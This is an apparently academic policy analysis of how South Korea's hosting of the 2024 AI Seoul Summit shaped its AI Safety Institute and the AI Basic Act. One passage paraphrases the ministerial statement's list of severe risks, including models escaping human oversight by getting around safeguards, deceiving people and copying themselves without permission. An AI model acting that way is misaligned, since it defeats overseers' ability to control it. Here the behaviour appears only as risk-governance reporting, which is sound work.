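Yoon's emphasis had changed by the Seoul summit. In *Opening Remarks by President Yoon Suk Yeol at the AI Seoul Summit*, Yoon (2024) praised Britain and the United States for leading the way with their AI safety institutes and said that South Korea would launch one too, as a "node of the global network". He welcomed the UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI but did not repeat his call for a UN organisation. One short speech can't establish that policy had changed, but his new proposal followed the British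 and American model, which is some evidence that South Korea was imitating them.

Yoon had reasons to stay close to the British and American governments. He and the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, published a joint newspaper article the day before the summit. South Korea's science and foreign ministries had launched a working group on AI with the United States on 12 April 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert. Britain and the United States signed an agreement to cooperate on AI safety that same month, and a country without an institute would have found it harder to join such work. This kind of cooperation gives a government a practical reason to copy its partners, even without direct pressure.

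### Promises made before the summit

On 7 November 2023, six days after the hosting announcement, Lee told reporters in Seoul that his ministry would consider creating an AI safety research institute and a framework for safety testing. The Asia Business Daily's *Korea Leads Global AI Norm Discussions... Hosts AI Safety Summit* quotes him calling these "new agendas" from Bletchley. The ministry's English account uses almost the same words.

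This is the earliest sign of a Korean institute, and it fits the hosting explanation fairly well. Lee attributed the idea to the summit and promised only to think about it. If he had already been preparing a plan, he would have had every reason to mention it that day, since it would have made South Korea look like a leader. But he had just heard Sunak and the American vice-president, Kamala Harris, present their own institutes, so he might have promised the same review if another country had been named as host.

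The institute then seems to have dropped out of the main published plans. In February, The Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT Announces 2024 Work Plan* reported 773.7 billion won for AI in services such as health care and education, 58 billion won for next-generation AI and 9 billion won for research hubs at home and in the United States. It didn't mention a safety institute, though a newspaper summary could easily have left one out.

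A longer document, the AI-Semiconductor Initiative, followed on 25 April. This joint plan by several ministries has a detailed task list with dates and responsible ministries. The list includes a National AI Committee, the passage of the AI Basic Act and the Seoul summit, but no safety institute. The plan was mainly about technology and industry, so officials could have been preparing an institute elsewhere. Yet an agreed plan for an institute would have fitted in its chapter on AI norms, and Yoon announced one at the summit 26 days later. Either the decision came late or officials saved the news for the summit, and in both cases the summit influenced the date.

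The April plan shows that officials were already interested in the risks of advanced AI. One of its nine technology projects was AI safety. The ministries wanted to develop alignment techniques by 2027 so that people could keep control of highly capable and autonomous systems. They also wanted to fund work on deepfake detection and on AI that can explain its results. To explain their concern, they cited a report for the US State Department that warned of AI weapons and of losing control over artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with human-level abilities across most tasks. In 2023 the National Assembly's briefings had mentioned such dangers only in passing.

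The plan also gives some support to the frontier-ambitions explanation, because it puts safety research and support for industry in one strategy paper. AGI research and safety research were both due to start in 2025, and the plan described safety as a key precondition for a global competitive advantage. The presidential office's summary, *Leap to Global Top 3 in AI—Semiconductor, Advanced Biotechnology & Quantum Technology* (2024), adds that a successful summit would "solidify Korea's global leadership in AI". However, the plan funded safety research without creating a safety institution.

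The ministries also described the AI Basic Act, by which they still meant the merged bill of February 2023. Their summary lists the bill's duties for high-risk AI and watermarks for generative AI. Accounts of the merged bill from 2023 do not mention watermarks, so the labelling duty may have been a recent addition, but it was part of the government's plans before the summit. The summary includes no duty based on a model's size. Although it is only two lines long, a plan that also promised to build AGI would probably have mentioned a new regime for frontier models if the government had intended one.

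### Two days in May

The leaders met online on 21 May, with Yoon and Sunak as co-chairs. They had invited the heads of the other G7 countries, Singapore and Australia, and of the UN, the EU and the OECD, according to The Korea Times' *AI Seoul Summit to explore ideas on safety, innovation, inclusivity* (2024). Company executives joined them, and the heads of Samsung and Naver promised to make their AI safer, as Daum's *Global leaders vow to promote safe, inclusive AI at Seoul summit* (2024) reported. Yoon also announced the institute at this session, and Lee named ETRI as its home the next day.

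On 22 May, Lee and Donelan chaired a meeting of ministers in Seoul. Philippine News Agency's *Seoul summit adopts joint ministerial statement on safe, innovative AI* reports that representatives from 19 countries attended, along with executives from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The hosts invited China to this session but not to the leaders' session, the same arrangement as in Britain.

The foreign ministry held an AI Global Forum on the second day, in the same place and with mostly the same people. *The AI Seoul Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that there were technically two conferences. The forum, a Korean addition to the British series, gave the foreign ministry its own event alongside the science ministry's. It is another sign that the government wanted more from the occasion than a progress review.

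According to CSIS, the Seoul summit drew fewer attendees and somewhat less news coverage than Bletchley, as one would expect of a "mini summit". CSIS still credits it with turning the safety institute from an idea into an international effort. Japan and Canada had also announced institutes by then, though neither hosted a summit in the series, so a country clearly did not need to host a summit to found an institute.

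### Who widened the agenda

The Seoul summit dropped the word "safety" from its name, and its declaration called for "safe, innovative and inclusive AI". Innovation meant supporting research and industry, and inclusivity meant sharing AI's benefits between and within countries.

Most of the evidence suggests that South Korea wanted this change more than Britain did. In the two governments' announcement of the programme, the UK government's *UK and Republic of Korea to build on legacy of Bletchley Park* (2024), Donelan spoke of safe and responsible development, while Lee hoped for cooperation on "not only AI safety but also AI innovation and inclusion". Wang Yun-jong, a deputy director of South Korea's national security office, told reporters that the summit would consider AI's benefits as well as its dangers. Britain accepted the change, and Sunak endorsed all three goals in his joint article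 with Yoon.

Lee said in a briefing after Bletchley, though, that various countries had asked South Korea, as the next chair, to find more agenda items. The science ministry did not name the countries, and it had an interest in presenting its own preference as a request from others.

One of the added topics, low-power AI chips, has a fairly clear Korean origin. Lee answered those requests by stressing the need for such chips. The April plan then aimed to make South Korea the world leader in them, a goal that suits its large memory-chip industry. In May, Lee chaired the ministers' meeting, whose joint statement encouraged companies to use "low-power AI chips". Many governments worry about AI's electricity use, so others may have supported the phrase for their own reasons, but Lee probably had something to do with its inclusion.

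Opinions on the change differed. Maeil Business Newspaper's *Global leaders adopt Seoul Declaration at AI Seoul Summit* called agreement on innovation and inclusiveness the summit's biggest achievement. CSIS saw some merit in the complaint that extra topics diluted what had made Bletchley unusual. Judging by the change, Yoon seems to have wanted an international version of his domestic policy, in which safety accompanied industrial growth. Fear of frontier AI is unlikely to have been his main reason for hosting.

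### What the governments signed

The summit produced three texts from governments and one from companies. All four were voluntary.

| Text | Signatories | Main undertaking |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration, 21 May | 10 countries and the EU | Support efforts to create or expand safety institutes and similar bodies; make national rules work together |
| Seoul Statement of Intent, 21 May | The same | Cooperate on the science of AI safety and build a network of institutions |
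| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 22 May | 27 countries and the EU | Work on thresholds for severe risks from frontier AI before the French summit |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, 21 May | 16 companies | Publish a safety framework by the French summit |

The declaration contains few commitments that a government could break. In the text published with the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), the leaders supported "existing and ongoing efforts" to create or expand safety institutes, research programmes or other bodies, so a country without an institute could sign and do nothing. They also wanted national rules to be based on risk and to be interoperable, so that a company can comply in several countries without starting again in each. Korean lawmakers had adopted a risk-based approach in 2021, so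 basing rules on risk required nothing new of them.

The Statement of Intent, an annex to the declaration, gives more detail on what institutes would do together. The leaders wrote that such steps "may include" sharing information about models' capabilities and risks, monitoring incidents, building joint tests and data sets, and agreeing on compatible methods, so again none of this was required. But the promised network mattered to South Korea because a government needs an institute or something like it to take part. South Korea had helped to create the network as co-chair and would have looked foolish if it had nobody to send.

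The ministers went further on frontier models, recognising their role in establishing "frameworks for managing risks" from such models in their own jurisdictions and in promoting credible outside evaluations of models developed there that could pose severe risks. These included models that could meaningfully help non-state groups to make or use chemical or biological weapons, and models that could escape human oversight by getting around safeguards, deceiving people, or copying and adapting themselves without permission. The ministers planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which risks would become severe without adequate safeguards, and aimed to have proposals ready before the French summit.

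China did not join the statement, as Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* notes. The statement lists 27 countries, but reportedly only 19 sent representatives, so some apparently signed without attending.

The frontier duty in the AI Basic Act uses a different kind of threshold from the one in this passage, which makes the passage a doubtful source for it. Chairing a discussion of severe risks and domestic frameworks may well have made South Korea want a framework of its own. But the ministers suggested judging a model by its capabilities, tendencies, safeguards, likely misuse and setting, and did not mention training compute. Under their approach, a small model that could help someone design a pathogen might cross the line even if a huge but harmless one did not. The Korean threshold is based on training compute and takes no account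 of what a model can do. That number had a precedent in the American executive order of October 2023 but none in the Seoul texts.

The summit could still have given lawmakers a reason to impose a duty on frontier AI, even if they took the compute threshold from the United States. A compute threshold is much easier to write into law than a capability that no one has yet defined. However, 26 other countries signed the same ministerial statement, so signing it cannot alone explain why South Korea legislated. For the summit to explain the law, hosting it must have had some further effect, such as attracting Korean lawmakers' attention or creating a wish to set an example.

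### What Naver and Samsung promised

Naver and Samsung Electronics were the only Korean companies among the first 16 to accept the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine of the others were American, and the rest came from Canada, France, China and the United Arab Emirates. Six Korean companies signed a separate, broader corporate pledge at the summit.

The companies' main promise was to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the French summit in February 2025. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced in full in AGORA's archive of AI policy documents, sets out what each framework should cover. The company chooses thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, explains how it chose them and gives concrete examples. It also describes how it will keep its models below those thresholds and what it will do if a model reaches them. If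 safeguards cannot reduce the risk enough, the company must not develop or deploy the model.

Companies also promised to assess risks before deployment and, where appropriate, before and during training. They agreed to assign staff and resources to this work and report publicly on what they had done. The text doesn't provide for an inspector or penalties. Each company sets its own risk thresholds, so a lenient company could keep every promise while accepting risks that a stricter one would refuse.

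The commitments apply only to frontier AI, defined as general-purpose models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. According to the April plan, the technology gap with the United States had begun to widen again after generative AI appeared. Korean companies such as Naver and Samsung could therefore reasonably have expected the strictest commitments to cover few or none of their models. They would still have to publish a framework, but writing one takes little work if none of their models are near the thresholds yet.

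For this reason, the signatures are poor evidence for the domestic-champions explanation. Naver and Samsung gained a place beside OpenAI and Google at a summit in their own capital and gave up little in return. Signing a voluntary text does not show that they wanted a binding one. A company might even sign hoping that self-regulation would make a law unnecessary, as Korean companies had argued for years.

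Several clauses of the commitments give a role to a company's "home government", the government of the country where it has its headquarters. That government can evaluate models, advise on thresholds and receive details too sensitive to publish. These clauses may have mattered more to the South Korean government than to the companies. In May 2024 South Korea had no body responsible for evaluating frontier models, and once two Korean companies had signed, the government had a concrete use for one. The same was true of other home governments, however, and the commitments do not require any of them to build an institute.

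### Obligation or prior decision

Hosting the summit may have obliged South Korea to act, or the government may have already decided to act and sought the role to show off its decision or win support for it. In the second case, the summit would be a result of the change in Korean policy rather than its cause.

Before November 2023, South Korea had decided to seek influence over digital norms and to pass an AI law centred on high-risk uses. This partly supports the second reading, since a government with those aims had an obvious interest in co-hosting. But neither project included a safety institute or a duty for frontier models. At Bletchley, the Korean delegation told its partners that South Korea favoured minimal regulation that would not slow industry's growth.

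The first reading better explains the institute. The ministry described the institute as a topic that had emerged from Bletchley and started a review within a week, and Yoon announced the result at the Seoul summit, which his government was hosting. South Korea's Software Policy & Research Institute wrote in July 2024 that the government had made its plan official at the summit. That wording allows for an unofficial plan in the preceding months, which would be expected after a review. Only a proposal from the summer of 2023 or earlier would overturn this reading.

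The obligation can still be read in two ways. In the stronger reading, South Korea would not have founded an institute in 2024 without the summit. In the weaker one, it would have copied Britain and the United States anyway, and the summit only set the date of the announcement. The public record up to May is consistent with both. Yoon's praise for the British and American institutes suggests that he took the model from them, and the institute's absence from the April plan suggests that the summit either sped up the decision or delayed its announcement. Only internal papers from the spring of 2024 could show which reading is correct.

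The sequence of events up to May 2024 is at most weak evidence that hosting the summit led to the Act's duty on frontier models. The government described its bill in April without any such duty, and a month later its minister co-chaired a meeting that treated frontier models as a separate problem for national policy. Nobody at the summit promised a Korean law on frontier models, so if hosting influenced that part of the Act, the effect should be visible in the bills that lawmakers introduced afterwards.

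## May to November 2024: founding the AI Safety Institute

Lee Jong-ho named ETRI as the home of the new institute on 22 May 2024, when little else about the project was in place. He told reporters that companies such as OpenAI and Google were driving another wave of innovation, but that the government could not ignore anxiety about the risks to society. Daum's report of the briefing mentions no opening date, budget or number of staff. In *The AI Safety Institute Network*, the think tank Centre for Future Generations compared the countries that had just agreed to cooperate, but left out South Korea and four others because they had announced so little detail.

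ETRI's president, Bang Seung-chan, soon began looking for a director. At a press conference on 27 June he named Ha Jung-woo, who ran an AI centre at Naver's cloud company, as one candidate, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Who Is the First Director of Korea's AI Safety Research Institute*. The day before, the government had allowed state-funded research institutes to spend their technology royalties on salaries. ETRI had earned 101.2 billion won in royalties over three years, so it could now hope to hire from private companies.

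Over the summer, *Global AI Safety Institutes* (Yoo, Noh and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the British, American and Japanese institutes as possible models for South Korea's. The researchers, who worked for a state-funded software policy institute, wrote that the Korean institute still needed a defined role and should make AI safe without holding back private innovation.

On 26 September the government set a November deadline for opening the institute, according to MLex's *South Korea to set up AI safety institute by November* (2024). The deadline was part of a strategy that also called for passing the AI law and making South Korea one of the top three countries in AI technology by 2027. The science ministry presented the details of the institute on 18 October to the Information and Communication Strategy Committee, whose 25 members include the prime minister. The committee approved a cloud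 computing plan that day, but the ministry shared the institute's plan only for information, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Government to Open AI Safety Research Institute in November*.

By then officials had visited Britain, the United States and Japan to study their institutes, and a preparatory committee had helped design Korea's. The institute would have three divisions, for safety policy, evaluation and technology. Its goals were to improve the scientific understanding of AI safety, develop safety policy and help Korean AI companies make their products safe.

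The ministry meant to open the institute before 20 November, when the international network of institutes would first meet in San Francisco, but missed that date by a week. The government appointed Kim Myung-joo, a professor of information security at Seoul Women's University, as director on 12 November, as MLex's *South Korea appoints AI ethics expert to head AI Safety Institute* (2024) reported. Kim went to San Francisco as director before the institute opened.

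### The network's first meeting

The network had ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States, which became chair. They discussed the testing of general-purpose models, risk assessment for advanced AI, and synthetic content (text, images or sound produced by AI).

South Korea had played little part in the technical work until then. American, British and Singaporean experts had led the network's first joint test, a trial run on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B model. They tested its general knowledge, its tendency to make things up and its performance in several languages, and found that small differences in method could change the results. The Korea Times reported that Kim agreed South Korea would join Japan and Singapore in studying why AI gives different answers to the same question in different languages and cultures.

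South Korea pledged $1.8 million a year for four years, through its institute, for research on synthetic content. The total of $7.2 million was larger than any other pledge listed in *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*, a fact sheet from NIST, the American standards agency that housed the US institute. The fact sheet puts the pledges from all governments and foundations at more than $11 million, which seems to include only the first year of the Korean money. On that basis, South Korea's share was about 16%.

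The subject suited both the network and South Korean politics. Police had been dealing with a surge of deepfake sex crimes that year, and Kim said the government had already set aside money for deepfake countermeasures in 2025. The pledge may have drawn on that money, in which case South Korea was offering the network research the country already wanted for domestic reasons.

### Staff, money and legal basis

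The institute opened on 27 November on the fourth floor of a research centre in Pangyo, a technology district just south of Seoul and far from ETRI's headquarters in Daejeon. The October plan had allowed for ten ETRI staff, some people on loan from other bodies, and about 20 new posts from 2025. Eight ETRI employees were working there on opening day. The institute expected to have 18 staff by January and about 30 eventually, according to Asia Business Daily.

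The newspaper contrasted this with the British institute's 130 staff, some of whom reportedly earned as much as 200 million won a year. The British institute was unusually large. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) found that the more established institutes had 20 to 30 staff, so South Korea was planning an institute of ordinary size and starting with about a quarter of the planned staff.

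The government does not seem to have published a total budget when the institute opened. CSIS put most members' annual budgets at around $10 million, and Britain's at about $65 million. The $1.8 million a year for synthetic content covers one research programme, so we can't use it to judge whether the Korean institute's budget was near the usual figure.

The institute also opened without a law behind it, because the Assembly had not yet passed the AI Basic Act. The Act's provision on the institute became law when the government promulgated the Act on 21 January 2025. The institute began as a unit of ETRI, an existing research body, which made it quick to set up because ETRI could supply employees, contracts and a payroll without waiting for the Assembly. Japan had done much the same in February 2024, when it put its institute inside an existing information technology agency.

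### What its place inside ETRI implied

The science ministry promotes the AI industry, and the institute belonged to ETRI, a research body that the ministry funds. ETRI lists the institute beside its own laboratories, two of which work on AI, and job applicants apply through ETRI's recruitment website. No statute protected the director if he wanted to publish an embarrassing finding about a Korean product, and most of his first colleagues came from an organisation that develops AI itself. These ties do not prove that anyone interfered with the institute's research.

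The potential conflict became more concrete in August 2025, when ETRI began developing a large general-purpose model for a science ministry project as part of a consortium led by the company NC AI. If the institute evaluated that model, it would be checking work that its parent had helped to do and its ministry had commissioned.

Institutes elsewhere also had awkward hosts. Singapore's was part of a university, and Britain's was inside a ministry, where its research team reported directly to the minister. The American institute had perhaps the most suitable host, because NIST's ordinary work is measurement and standards. The Korean institute had an outside director and an office about 100 kilometres from ETRI's headquarters, which gave it some independence, though the director still depended on ETRI for staff.

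The institute also lacked guaranteed access to models, and moving it out of ETRI would not have solved that problem. It had no legal power to demand a model. It could test models that anyone can download, as the network had done with Llama, or use commercial services like any other customer. It needed the developer's consent to examine an unreleased model or one without its safeguards.

British and American officials also relied on consent, but they had more to offer the leading developers. According to Yoo and colleagues, the British institute had priority access to leading companies' models. Maeil Business Newspaper's *Korea officially launches AI Safety Institute* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the American institute in August 2024 that allowed evaluation before release. South Korea had no developer of that rank, so its institute could expect easier access to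 Korean models than to the most capable ones. Its membership of the network may have mattered for that reason, since foreign institutes could share methods and perhaps findings.

### A consortium of 24

On opening day, 24 organisations signed a memorandum of understanding with the institute and formed the Korea AI Safety Consortium. They included companies such as Naver, KT and Kakao, and universities such as Seoul National University, KAIST and Korea University. The members planned to develop and try out safety frameworks, cooperate on technology, and study how to respond to international safety rules, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Global Solidarity and Public-Private Cooperation Hub*. Kim said each member had proposed what it could contribute.

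The idea for the consortium probably came from the United States, whose institute had formed one in February with more than 200 organisations, including civil society groups as well as companies and universities. The science ministry described the Korean members as coming from industry, academia and research, which suggests that they did not include the digital rights groups that had been campaigning for an AI law since 2021.

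Joining required little of the companies and had clear uses. They could learn what foreign regulators were likely to ask for and influence the tests that the institute developed. Several already had staff for this work. Naver had set up a centre in January 2024 to oversee AI ethics and safety, LG's AI research arm had an ethics office, and SK Telecom had a team that managed AI risks. The institute gave these teams a national partner, and the companies' experts could partly make up for its small staff. But the institute would then depend for expertise on companies whose models it might evaluate.

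### Stated purposes

Officials gave so many reasons for the institute that each of the four explanations can claim at least one of them.

| Stated purpose | Who and when | Explanation it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Follow up the Seoul summit | Science ministry, November | Diplomatic hosting |
| Become a safety hub that represents the Asia-Pacific region | Science ministry, October | Diplomatic hosting |
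| Join the British and American institutes in a network | Yoon, May | Foreign pressure, as imitation |
| Help Korean AI companies make products safe | Science ministry, October | Domestic champions |
| Remove obstacles for Korean companies abroad | Kim, November | Foreign pressure, as market access |
| Support the goal of a top-three place in AI | Government strategy, September | Frontier ambitions |
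| Prepare for AI that could surpass humans | Bang, June | None of the four |

Kim's remarks about Europe were the most specific. In San Francisco he had asked European officials about ways to exempt Korean companies from some European procedures if they already complied with Korean AI law. This would require the two sets of rules to be similar, which explains why he hoped the coming Korean Act would be compatible with the EU's. He also told reporters that companies needed to consider foreign certification from the research stage onwards. These remarks are good evidence that Kim wanted the institute to help exporters, but much weaker evidence of why the government founded it, because Yoon announced the institute almost six months before Kim became director.

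The statement that the institute would not regulate anyone is even less useful for choosing between explanations. In CSIS's comparison, only the EU's office had a regulatory role, so a government that copied almost any other member would have said the same. Kim also had an immediate reason to say it, because the Assembly's committee had cleared the AI bill the day before and companies in the audience were waiting to learn what it would require of them.

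More sources link the institute to the summit than to any other cause, but these sources are not independent. The science ministry described the institute as a follow-up to the summit, and newspapers repeated the phrase. *AISI Career*, the Korea AI Safety Institute's recruitment page, also ties the institute's mission to the Seoul Declaration. A ministry that had just hosted a summit would want to show that it produced something, even if the ministry had decided to found an institute for other reasons.

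Bang's reason fits none of the four explanations. He told an ETRI conference in June that more people were predicting AI would surpass humans within five years, and The Asia Business Daily took him to mean that research on controlling it was urgent. Perhaps some officials simply thought the risks were serious. But Bang also headed a research body that stood to gain a new unit, so he had a reason to stress the danger. None of these speakers had to give up anything to state their reasons, so their statements don't show which reason mattered most.

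### Whether an institute was coming anyway

Nothing public shows that the government had planned or funded an institute before it knew about the summit, and the strategy papers of early 2024 apparently did not mention one. On 4 April, the government and private companies launched a joint council on AI strategy. Smart City Korea's *Government launches 'AI Strategy Highest Level Council'* (2024) lists research, specialist training and AI networks among the council's aims, but not a safety institute, though this short summary could have omitted one.

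Events after May are more informative. Officials announced the institute's divisions, goals and staff numbers five months after the summit. If they had spent a year preparing, they would probably have had these details ready to announce at the summit. A government copying foreign institutes without a deadline would also have had good reason to study them before promising its own. The Asia Business Daily does not date the study visits, though, so some could have taken place before May.

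The staffing also suggests a late decision. The institute opened with borrowed staff and expected to recruit from 2025, the first budget year that the government could plan after the summit. One would expect this if nobody had budgeted for the institute when the Assembly passed the 2024 budget in December 2023. However, governments often lend staff to new bodies, including ones they have planned for years.

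### Foreign requests and company lobbying

British and American officials could have asked South Korea to set up an institute through their shared work on the summit and the Korean-American working group on AI, but no such request is publicly known. Britain did want the model to spread. The UK government's *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes* presents the network as a follow-up to Britain's own institute. The Japanese Cabinet Office's *AISI 海外出張報告* (2024), a report by Japanese officials on their trip to Seoul, records that many countries there wanted a global network whose members would divide the work. It adds that the United States was planning an expert meeting for October, which may be the one that took place in November.

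This shows general enthusiasm for institutes, and possibly some peer pressure, but not that anyone demanded one from Seoul. South Korea could also have joined the network without founding an institute. CSIS noted just before the meeting that Kenya and Australia, both members, had not said whether they would create one. The network's mission statement, *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, 2024), describes the participants as safety institutes and "government mandated offices". An existing team at ETRI or the science ministry might have been enough, so wanting to join the network cannot by itself explain why South Korea founded a new institute.

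The network more plausibly explains the speed between September and November, because a foreign meeting with a fixed date can make a government act faster on a decision it has already made.

There is no public record of Naver, LG, other Korean companies or their trade associations asking for an institute or opposing one in the months before Yoon's announcement, though they may have done so privately. In the United States, by contrast, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed a letter in October 2024 asking Congress to give the American institute a permanent legal basis, and technology companies had sent a similar letter in July. CSIS welcomed these letters in a report that Microsoft had funded, but the letters themselves are public evidence that companies wanted the institute.

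Six Korean companies promised at the summit to consider feedback from safety institutes, and several later joined the consortium. They took these steps after the government had decided to found an institute, or on the day it announced the decision. Korean companies may have lobbied in private, and ministries consult them often enough that they would hardly need an open letter. But the evidence so far for the domestic-champions explanation shows only that the companies accepted the institute and found uses for it. Bang's interest in hiring Ha from Naver adds little support, because Bang wanted a well-known AI researcher and the government gave the post to an academic.

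## May to December 2024: how nineteen bills became the AI Basic Act

The merged bill of February 2023 lapsed when the 21st National Assembly's term ended on 29 May 2024, a week after the AI Seoul Summit. Observers had speculated that the parties might agree on the bill before the term ran out, but the parties did not. This suggests that hosting a summit was not enough by itself to get an AI law through the Assembly.

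The bill's failure is a little surprising, because lawmakers had already removed one of its most disputed parts. Minbyun, Jinbonet and two other groups (2024) recall in their joint opinion on the AI bills, *인공지능 법안에 대한 시민사회 의견서*, that the old Assembly deleted the principle "permit first, regulate later" after civil society objected. This had partly eased the deadlock of 2023 before the bill died, although the bill's critics still wanted much stronger duties.

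Rights groups also tried to use the summit. On 20 May Minbyun, an association of progressive lawyers, joined other groups in a statement that broadly welcomed the meeting and urged the Korean and other governments to adopt firm international rules on safety and human rights. By 29 May, there was no longer a Korean bill that they could try to strengthen.

### Nineteen bills in six months

Supporters of an AI law had to start again when the new Assembly convened on 30 May. Lee & Ko's *Latest Legislative Trends in Korea Regarding AI* (2024), a law firm's review, counts nine AI bills that lapsed with the previous Assembly. Yang counts thirteen, probably because he uses a broader definition. Opposition parties controlled the Assembly both before and after the April election, so a change of control does not explain why the second attempt succeeded.

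Ahn Cheol-soo of the ruling People Power Party filed his bill almost at once. Its serial number, 53, puts it among the first bills of the term. Shin & Kim's weekly legislative digest, *세종Law Focus* (2024), lists three more filed in the week of 17 to 23 June. Jo Incheol's had 19 sponsors, Kim Seong-won's had 11, and Jeong Jeom-sig's had 108, the number of seats the People Power Party held. Several other bills that week also had exactly 108 sponsors, so Jeong's was evidently the ruling party's official proposal.

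Lawmakers had filed ten AI bills by late September and eleven by 28 October. On 21 November a subcommittee merged nineteen, so lawmakers had filed eight more in little more than three weeks, when the two main parties were already close to a deal. Some of the late sponsors may have had new ideas, while others may have wanted their names on a law that was about to pass. According to Shin & Kim's list of sponsors, the ruling party filed five of the nineteen bills, the opposition filed twelve, and two were joint.

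Most of the bills were variations on the one that had just lapsed. Lee & Ko found that their basic structure differed little from the old Assembly's bills. But some provisions were new. The joint opinion by Minbyun and its partners compares the first eleven bills clause by clause and shows who proposed what.

| Provision | Who proposed it among the first eleven bills | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
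| Safety duty above a threshold of training compute | Jeong Jeom-sig (ruling party) | In the Act, and no longer limited to generative AI |
| Duty to report on high-risk foundation models | Kim Woo-young (opposition) | No separate duty, but companies above the compute threshold must report to the science minister |
| AI Safety Institute | Ahn Cheol-soo and Jeong Jeom-sig (both ruling party) | In the Act |
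| List of high-risk fields | Ten of the eleven bills | In the Act, as high-impact AI |
| Labels on AI-generated content | Three bills from each side | In the Act |
| Impact assessment | Lee Hoon-ki (opposition) | In the Act, as a duty to make an effort |
| Prohibited AI | Kwon Chil-seung (opposition) | Dropped |

The Korea Times' *First public hearing on AI law held in National Assembly* describes a ruling party that put industry first and an opposition more concerned with safety. That is roughly right for the bills as a whole, but individual clauses did not always follow this split. The ruling party proposed both the compute duty and the institute, the two provisions closest to the international discussion of AI safety. "Permit first, regulate later" reappeared in one bill from each side.

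The table also makes the removal of the provision on prohibited AI, which followed complaints from companies, look less important. Only one of the first eleven bills, Kwon's, had proposed such a provision. It left the list of banned uses entirely to a later decree and allowed broad exceptions, such as searching for missing children or catching criminals, if the National AI Committee had considered them. Removing a provision with so little support took much less influence than blocking one that most sponsors wanted.

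Hwang Hee, an opposition lawmaker, proposed the bill closest to the European approach. Its list of high-risk uses closely matches the Korean list of November 2021, and much of the rest resembles the rival bill of February 2023. It also gave users the right to object to a company's use of high-risk AI or refuse it. His colleagues did not adopt most of this.

Two features of the Act seem to have been added late. None of the first eleven bills listed pupil assessment as a high-risk use. On 31 October, the four groups complained about the omission and pointed out that foreign rules treated education as high-risk. The Act passed in December covers it. The Act's term "high-impact AI" is also missing from the first eleven bills, nine of which use "high-risk area" instead. Both changes must have come from the eight later bills or the committee's own redrafting. The groups may have influenced the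 addition of pupil assessment, though a lawmaker reading the EU's list could have noticed the same gap.

### The first compute threshold

Jeong's bill contained the first safety duty based on training compute. The four groups found no other such duty in the first eleven bills, and the remaining eight came months later. No such duty appears in accounts of the old Assembly's bills either.

The clause applied to companies that provided generative AI products or services if the cumulative training compute exceeded a threshold. According to Lee & Ko's summary, it required these companies to identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout the system's life, and to set up a risk management system to monitor and respond to safety incidents. Article 32 of the Act contains almost the same two requirements. Jeong left the threshold to the Enforcement Decree, so in June 2024 nobody could tell which models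 the duty would cover.

The government's 25 April summary of its plans for the AI law included no duty based on a model's size, but by 23 June the ruling party had proposed one. The summit took place between those dates, and Jeong filed his bill about four weeks after it. This timing is the best evidence so far that hosting the summit influenced the frontier rules.

But the EU also completed its AI Act in May 2024, as Yoo and colleagues note in their report on safety institutes. The old merged bill expired in the same two months, which forced its supporters to write a new text. That bill dated from February 2023, before any government had adopted a compute threshold. Anyone redrafting it in June 2024 would naturally have looked at what other countries had done since, even without a summit in Seoul. Some of the summit's apparent influence may therefore come from the electoral calendar.

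The clause has several possible foreign sources. The American executive order of October 2023 set its threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The EU's Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup>. The Act measures the "cumulative" amount of computation, a word that Lee & Ko also uses for Jeong's threshold but that the American order does not use. One shared adjective, read in translation, is weak evidence, but it suggests that the clause drew on the EU's Act rather than the American order.

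The wording of the first requirement is even less useful for identifying its source. The companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul promised to assess risks across the AI lifecycle, but the G7 countries had used very similar language seven months earlier, in their October 2023 Hiroshima code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. A Korean drafter could have taken the phrase from either text.

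Kim Woo-young, an opposition politician with no reason to advertise Yoon's diplomacy, also proposed a special duty for powerful models in his bill. It applied to high-risk foundation models, which developers train for general use and then adapt to many tasks. Providers would have had to report information about training data, the results of safety evaluations and their cybersecurity measures. This resembles the American order, under which developers reported their safety tests and security measures to the government. Because politicians from rival parties proposed related ideas within a few months, a common foreign source is a more likely explanation than loyalty to Yoon's summit. But the summit may have made those foreign sources better known to both of them.

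The published summaries don't show who drafted Jeong's clause or why. The science ministry could have supplied it, as ministries often do for a governing party, or the party's staff could have written it. In Shin & Kim's digest, the bill's stated purpose is to support the sound development of AI, build trust, protect people's rights and dignity, and strengthen national competitiveness. Almost any AI law could have the same stated purpose, and it doesn't mention the summit or a foreign model. We can trace the compute duty to a particular bill and week, but not to a motive. A drafting note or committee minutes that cited the ministers' discussion of thresholds in Seoul would greatly strengthen the hosting explanation. If those documents cited only the EU's Act, imitation would be the better explanation.

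There is no sign that rights groups asked for a compute threshold before Jeong proposed it, although they supported the idea afterwards. In October the four groups noted with some approval that his bill contained a safety duty for generative AI, and asked lawmakers to extend it to general-purpose AI above a certain level of risk. They argued that companies would also use such models for prediction and decisions, which a rule about generated text and images would not cover. The Act's safety duty is not limited to generative AI. The groups' main worries about large models were copyright and privacy, rather than loss of control or weapons.

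### The institute's place in the bills

The origin of the institute clause is easier to trace. Yoon had already announced the institute when Ahn and Jeong, both members of his party, filed their bills, so they were giving a legal basis to something their own government had promised.

The law firm Lee & Ko connects these clauses with the Bletchley Declaration, the Seoul Declaration and the Seoul Statement of Intent. This is the firm's interpretation, not a reason the sponsors gave, but it fits the dates. So the summit seems to have influenced this part of the Act indirectly, through the government's decision to found an institute.

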